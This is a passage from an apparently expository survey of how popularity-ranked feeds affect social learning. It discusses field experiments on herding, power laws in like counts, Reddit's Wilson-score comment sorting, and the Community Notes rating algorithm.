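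Correlation neglect affects Dasaratha and He's model of a feed less than one might expect. A user who treats the six, eight or ten signals in a feed as independent, and each as accurate as their own signal, will follow the majority rule, just as rational users do below the critical virality weight. Neglect therefore does not change the critical weight for such feeds, and it does not make users worse off below that weight.

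Neglecting correlation can matter above the critical weight. Users who neglect it would follow even the narrow majorities that rational users often disregard in favor of their own signals, so more communities would probably end up misled.

None of these experiments tests that prediction, because none has people endorse several signals at once in a feed ranked by popularity. A simple test of group endorsement would show readers three posts with one like each and vary only whether the likes came from three people or one.

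## Field experiments and platform data on popularity and accuracy

The feed model predicts that identical communities can end up with different popular posts, because early endorsements affect what later users see. Field experiments support this part of the model, but they provide little evidence about whether truth spreads, since they measured downloads and votes and the participants had no fact to learn.

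### The same songs in parallel worlds

Any real community has only one history, so it is hard to tell how much of it was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several copies of one market. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the rest at random to eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many people in their world had downloaded each song.

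They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first version showed the songs in random order with download counts beside them, while the second put the most downloaded songs first. Both times, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the ranked version. The songs that independent visitors downloaded most rarely did badly, and those they downloaded least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

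The ranked version is closer to the feed model, where popularity matters only because it determines what people see. But its visitors could scroll through all 48 songs, whereas users in the model see only a handful of posts. The comparison between the two versions is also imperfect, because 74 percent of visitors to the ranked version were female, compared with 36 percent in the other. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much.

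The endorsements in the data are also grouped by visitor. Visitors to the ranked worlds downloaded 1.4 songs on average, but at least half downloaded none, so those who downloaded any averaged at least 2.8. The analysis treats downloads song by song, so it doesn't show whether this grouping made the worlds differ more from one another.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a harsher test, with 12,207 participants, that inverted the songs' true popularity so that unpopular songs looked like hits. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. A feed with false popularity counts would probably recover less easily, because anyone can judge a song by listening to it, while a user with a signal of precision 0.55 knows little about whether a post is true.

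### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), measured the effect of a single early vote by giving some new comments on a Reddit-like news site a fake first vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. According to a press report that Observatório da Imprensa reposted, 4,049 comments received a fake up-vote and 1,942 a fake down-vote. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to up-vote a comment with a fake up-vote than an untreated one.

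Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit itself. They subtracted the fake vote before comparing final scores. The average effects in the two studies were:

| Setting | Items in the experiment | Fake up-vote | Fake down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | 101,281 | +25% | no overall effect |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
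| Reddit comments | 96,486 | no significant effect | −37% |

On the news site, fake down-votes attracted both more down-votes and more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two cancelled out. On Reddit, fake down-votes had a lasting negative effect on scores. This may be because votes on Reddit also change an item's rank, so fewer people see a down-voted comment and can correct it. It is harder to explain why fake up-votes did not appear to raise the scores of Reddit comments. That result is also less certain than the table suggests, because some of Glenski and Weninger's other statistical tests did find an increase.

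A fake vote could raise scores by changing people's opinions or by drawing in different voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the votes attracted different types of people, and concludes that changes of opinion were at least a significant part of the effect. Up-votes snowballed in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A discussion of phone batteries might therefore be less prone to herding than one about an election.

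Ranking can produce unpredictable results by itself. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which people rated stories shown in different orders. Ordering by earlier votes made the outcomes highly inconsistent because small early differences grew. Random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people more uninteresting stories. A platform faces this trade-off when it shows users random signals first.

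Voters may also be a small minority of users. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25 percent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. In the feed model, everyone endorses the same number of posts, so no small group has disproportionate influence. If a few active people cast most of the votes on a real platform, their beliefs could affect the popularity of many posts.

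### Whether people want to share the truth

The feed model assumes that users want to endorse true posts. Dasaratha and He cite papers by Pennycook and colleagues in support, including *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), which backs the assumption only in part. According to McAdams, it showed that subtle prompts about accuracy can improve the quality of what people share. This suggests that people care about accuracy to some extent, unless participants were trying to please the experimenters. But accuracy can't already have guided every decision to share, or the prompts would have had nothing to improve.

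People's own accounts may not show why they vote as they do. Glenski and Weninger describe a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on their votes, which is hard to reconcile with the voting experiments.

Inattention may do less harm in the feed model than expected. Suppose some users endorse posts from their feed at random and the rest follow the majority rule. The random endorsers reproduce the mix of true and false posts they see, while the others exaggerate its imbalance. In the earlier example with seven posts per feed, ranked purely by popularity, the misleading steady state disappears once more than about 56 percent of users endorse at random. But viral accuracy in the informative steady state also falls, from 0.88 to about 0.78.

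An attraction to stories that happen to be false would be more harmful. In McAdams's model, people check each story they hear against a private signal and pass on only those that seem true, so repeated sharing filters out falsehoods. But people keep attractive stories without checking them. These stories crowd out the others, which then pass through fewer checks, so even the unattractive stories in circulation are less likely to be true.

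McAdams contrasts political falsehoods with recipes. Trattner, Moesslang and Elsweiler (2018) found that the more widely shared recipes on Allrecipes.com tended to be both tastier and healthier. Cooks can taste the result, but few people can check a claim of election fraud for themselves. Similarly, the feed model has no misleading steady state when private signals are precise enough.

### What like counts can reveal

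The feed model also predicts how popularity varies across posts, which researchers can observe without knowing what anyone believes. Popular posts appear in more feeds and so receive more endorsements. Among posts on the same side, a post with r popularity points gains new ones in proportion to r + δ, where

δ = (1 − λ)(1 + C)/λ.

The constant δ comes from feed slots that the platform fills at random, which give every post the same chance of appearing. δ is zero if the platform ranks purely by popularity.

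Proposition 4 of Dasaratha and He gives the distribution that results once a community has settled. For large r, the share of true posts with r points is proportional to r^(−γ), which is a power law with exponent

γ = 2 + q(1 + δ)/m.

Here m is the average number of endorsements that true posts receive from each user. For false posts, 1 − q replaces q, and m counts endorsements of false posts. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, so a larger share of posts are very popular. At an exponent of 2.2, posts with 100 points are about 160 times as common as posts with 1,000.

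It follows that true posts have the heavier tail if viral accuracy is above q, and false posts have it if viral accuracy is below q, as in every misleading steady state. In the earlier example, with ranking purely by popularity, the exponents are:

| Community | True posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|
| Informative steady state | 2.18 | about 34 |
| Misleading steady state | about 19 | 2.15 |
| Everyone endorses at random | 2.33 | 2.33 |

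True and false posts have very different exponents in the first two rows, but an observer can see this only after sorting the posts by truth. In the pooled posts, the heavier tail dominates, and its exponent is 2.18 in an informed community and 2.15 in a misled one. Even users with no beliefs would produce an exponent of 2.33. A power law in like counts is therefore consistent with the model, but it is almost no evidence that people learn as the model assumes or that they have learned the truth.

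Dasaratha and He cite two studies of Twitter as evidence of power laws on social media: a 2010 analysis by Kwak and colleagues, and Garg and Fetzer's *Political expression of academics on Twitter* (2025). Garg and Fetzer studied 99,274 academics from 2016 to 2022 and found exponents ranging from 2.64 for likes to 3.34 for posts written. These exponents describe totals per account, whereas Proposition 4 concerns points per post. Follower counts and academic citations also follow power laws, as does the number of posts people write, even though writing a post isn't an endorsement.

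Other data suggest that the shape of the distribution reveals little about its cause. *Science and Facebook* (2017) finds that shares of more than 150,000 Facebook posts fit the same rescaled curve as citations of scientific papers. The paper takes this as a sign of a common growth mechanism, but scientists don't choose their citations from a ranked feed of seven posts. In *Social Contagion* (2012), a measure of how far stories spread within tightly connected groups has a lognormal distribution on Digg but resembles a power law on Twitter. The paper attributes the difference to who follows whom, which the feed model leaves out.

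Evidence on true and false news is closer to what the model predicts about misled communities. McAdams cites Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) as finding that false news often spreads faster and farther than true news. This looks like a heavier tail for falsehoods, but entertaining false stories could spread widely even where most people know the right answer.

A better test would take one factual question at a time, sort posts by the answer they support, and compare the tails of the two popularity distributions. *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (2021) uses a similar method for categories of news outlet, fitting separate power laws to likes and reshares on Twitter and Gab and testing whether the exponents differ. But outlet categories are a poor substitute for truth, because a reliable outlet can publish a false story. Following the same question in many separate communities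 would also help, because the model predicts that the communities will settle into two distinct groups above the critical virality weight.

### Reddit's change to comment sorting

Reddit changed its comment sorting in 2009 to weaken the advantage of early votes. In a passage that Dasaratha and He quote from Reddit's blog, Randall Munroe describes how a comment with a few early up-votes moves to the top, where more people read it and vote on it. *New best comment sorting system*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the new "best" order, which was meant to help good comments posted late.

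Instead of counting votes, the new order ranks comments by a cautious estimate of the share of readers who would up-vote them. If a share p of n votes are up-votes, the estimate is the lower end of a confidence interval that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

EFAVDB's *Ranking revisited* explains the formula, in which z sets the level of confidence. At the usual 95 percent level, a comment with one up-vote and no down-votes scores 0.21, one with 10 up-votes and 1 down-vote scores 0.62, and one with 40 up-votes and 20 down-votes scores 0.54. These scores rank the comments in the same order as Munroe's example, which Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes.

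The formula treats votes as independent, which the voting experiments give reason to doubt. It gives the comment with 10 up-votes and 1 down-vote a score of 0.62, and ranks a comment with 75 up-votes and 25 down-votes higher, at 0.66. But if any two votes on a comment have a correlation of 0.1 once its quality is fixed, 11 votes count as 5.5 independent ones, and 100 votes count as only 9.2. The scores then become 0.49 and 0.43, which reverses the order. Ignoring correlation therefore favors comments with many votes, which are often the early ones.

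The new order also can't help a comment that few people see. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that late comments still often fail to get the roughly 25 votes they need to compete. It also reports that the forum r/AmItheAsshole had better discussions after putting all new posts into "contest" mode, which shuffles the comments and hides their scores. This is a small-scale version of showing random signals first, though the forum ran the study itself and judged the quality of discussion rather than whether the comments were true.

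### Notes that need agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021 and X now runs, deals with correlation between voters more directly. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. By October 2024, volunteers had written 1.28 million notes on 738,000 posts and given 78.8 million ratings, or about 62 per note. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview published in Asterisk, a team member describes wanting notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful.

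Raters call a note "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", which count as 0, 0.5 and 1, as *Community Notes by X* explains. The algorithm then looks for the values that best predict all the ratings. *Understanding Birdwatch* gives the formula for the predicted rating of note n by user u:

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u)·f(n).

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(u) is how lenient the rater is. The product f(u)·f(n) measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The note's own helpfulness, i(n), is what the other terms leave unexplained, and X shows the note only if i(n) is high enough. The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without data on who is on the left or right. It penalizes large values of i(n) more heavily than large viewpoint terms, so it attributes as much as it can to viewpoint.

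Suppose 90 raters lean left and 10 lean right. One note appeals to 90 percent of the left and 20 percent of the right, and another appeals to 70 percent of each. The first note has more support overall, 83 percent against 70 percent. But if the algorithm represents the two sides as +1 and −1, it models the first note's ratings as a midpoint of 55 percent, plus or minus 35 points for viewpoint. Leaving aside the penalties and differences in leniency, the second note ranks higher because its midpoint is 70 percent. Adding more left-leaning raters wouldn't change this, so the method limits a large group's influence, as Kao and Couzin's subgroups do.

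Some evidence supports this approach. Politically balanced groups of laypeople can identify misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. In surveys during the early rollout, people with different political views found the selected notes helpful, and the notes improved their understanding of the posts. However, the algorithm optimizes for helpfulness, and people on both sides can find a note helpful even if it isn't correct.

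Coverage is limited because a note appears only after enough people with different viewpoints have rated it highly. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that notes on X appear too slowly. It adds that X responded to such criticism by announcing a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025. A late note must counter popularity the post has already gained. Coordinated raters can also fake agreement between groups, according to *Gaming Consensus*, and X has introduced countermeasures.

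### When both sides share a source

Agreement between opposing groups is strong evidence that a note is correct when one of them has a reason to look for mistakes. Suppose a note corrects a post that is popular on the left. Right-leaning raters like the note's conclusion, so they approve it 90 percent of the time if it is correct and 80 percent if it is wrong. Left-leaning raters approve it 60 percent of the time if it is correct and 10 percent if it is wrong. If their judgments are independent given the truth, approval from one rater on each side multiplies the odds that the note is correct by 6.75. Nearly all of this increase comes from the left-leaning rater, whose approval alone multiplies the odds by 6.

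Now suppose the note relies on a news-agency report that both sides trust, and the raters check the note only against that report. If the report is wrong, the left-leaning raters can't tell, so they approve the note as often as they would if the report were right. By Goldman's test, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the report. The algorithm can't detect the problem because its viewpoint term captures only what divides raters, so a mistake that both sides accept raises i(n) just as real helpfulness would.

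Two groups can also make the same mistake when their sources are separate. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) study messages that sometimes change as people pass them on. They cite data on one online meme that people reposted more than 470,000 times, where about 11 percent of copies introduced a change. Suppose that at each step a message against a claim turns into one for it 10 percent of the time, and the reverse happens 5 percent of the time. After ten steps, 73 percent of the messages support the claim if it is true, and 54 percent support it if it is false. A majority in each group could then support a false claim, even if every message came from its own independent source.

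A reader who knew these rates could still learn the truth from enough messages by checking whether the share was closer to 73 or 54 percent. Jackson and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the relative rates of the two kinds of change can prevent the reader from learning the truth, however many independent sources the reader has. The reader can learn less as the chains get longer.

Requiring agreement between left- and right-leaning raters can also hide good evidence. If left-leaning raters rejected every note that criticized their side, even a correct one with many independent sources would fail. Raters' politics may also have little to do with where they get their information. If the question is whether a phone's battery overheats, left- and right-leaning users may all have read the same review, while two engineers with the same politics may have tested different phones. For such questions,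 a platform would do better to group raters by the evidence they rely on, which it could learn by asking them to name their source.
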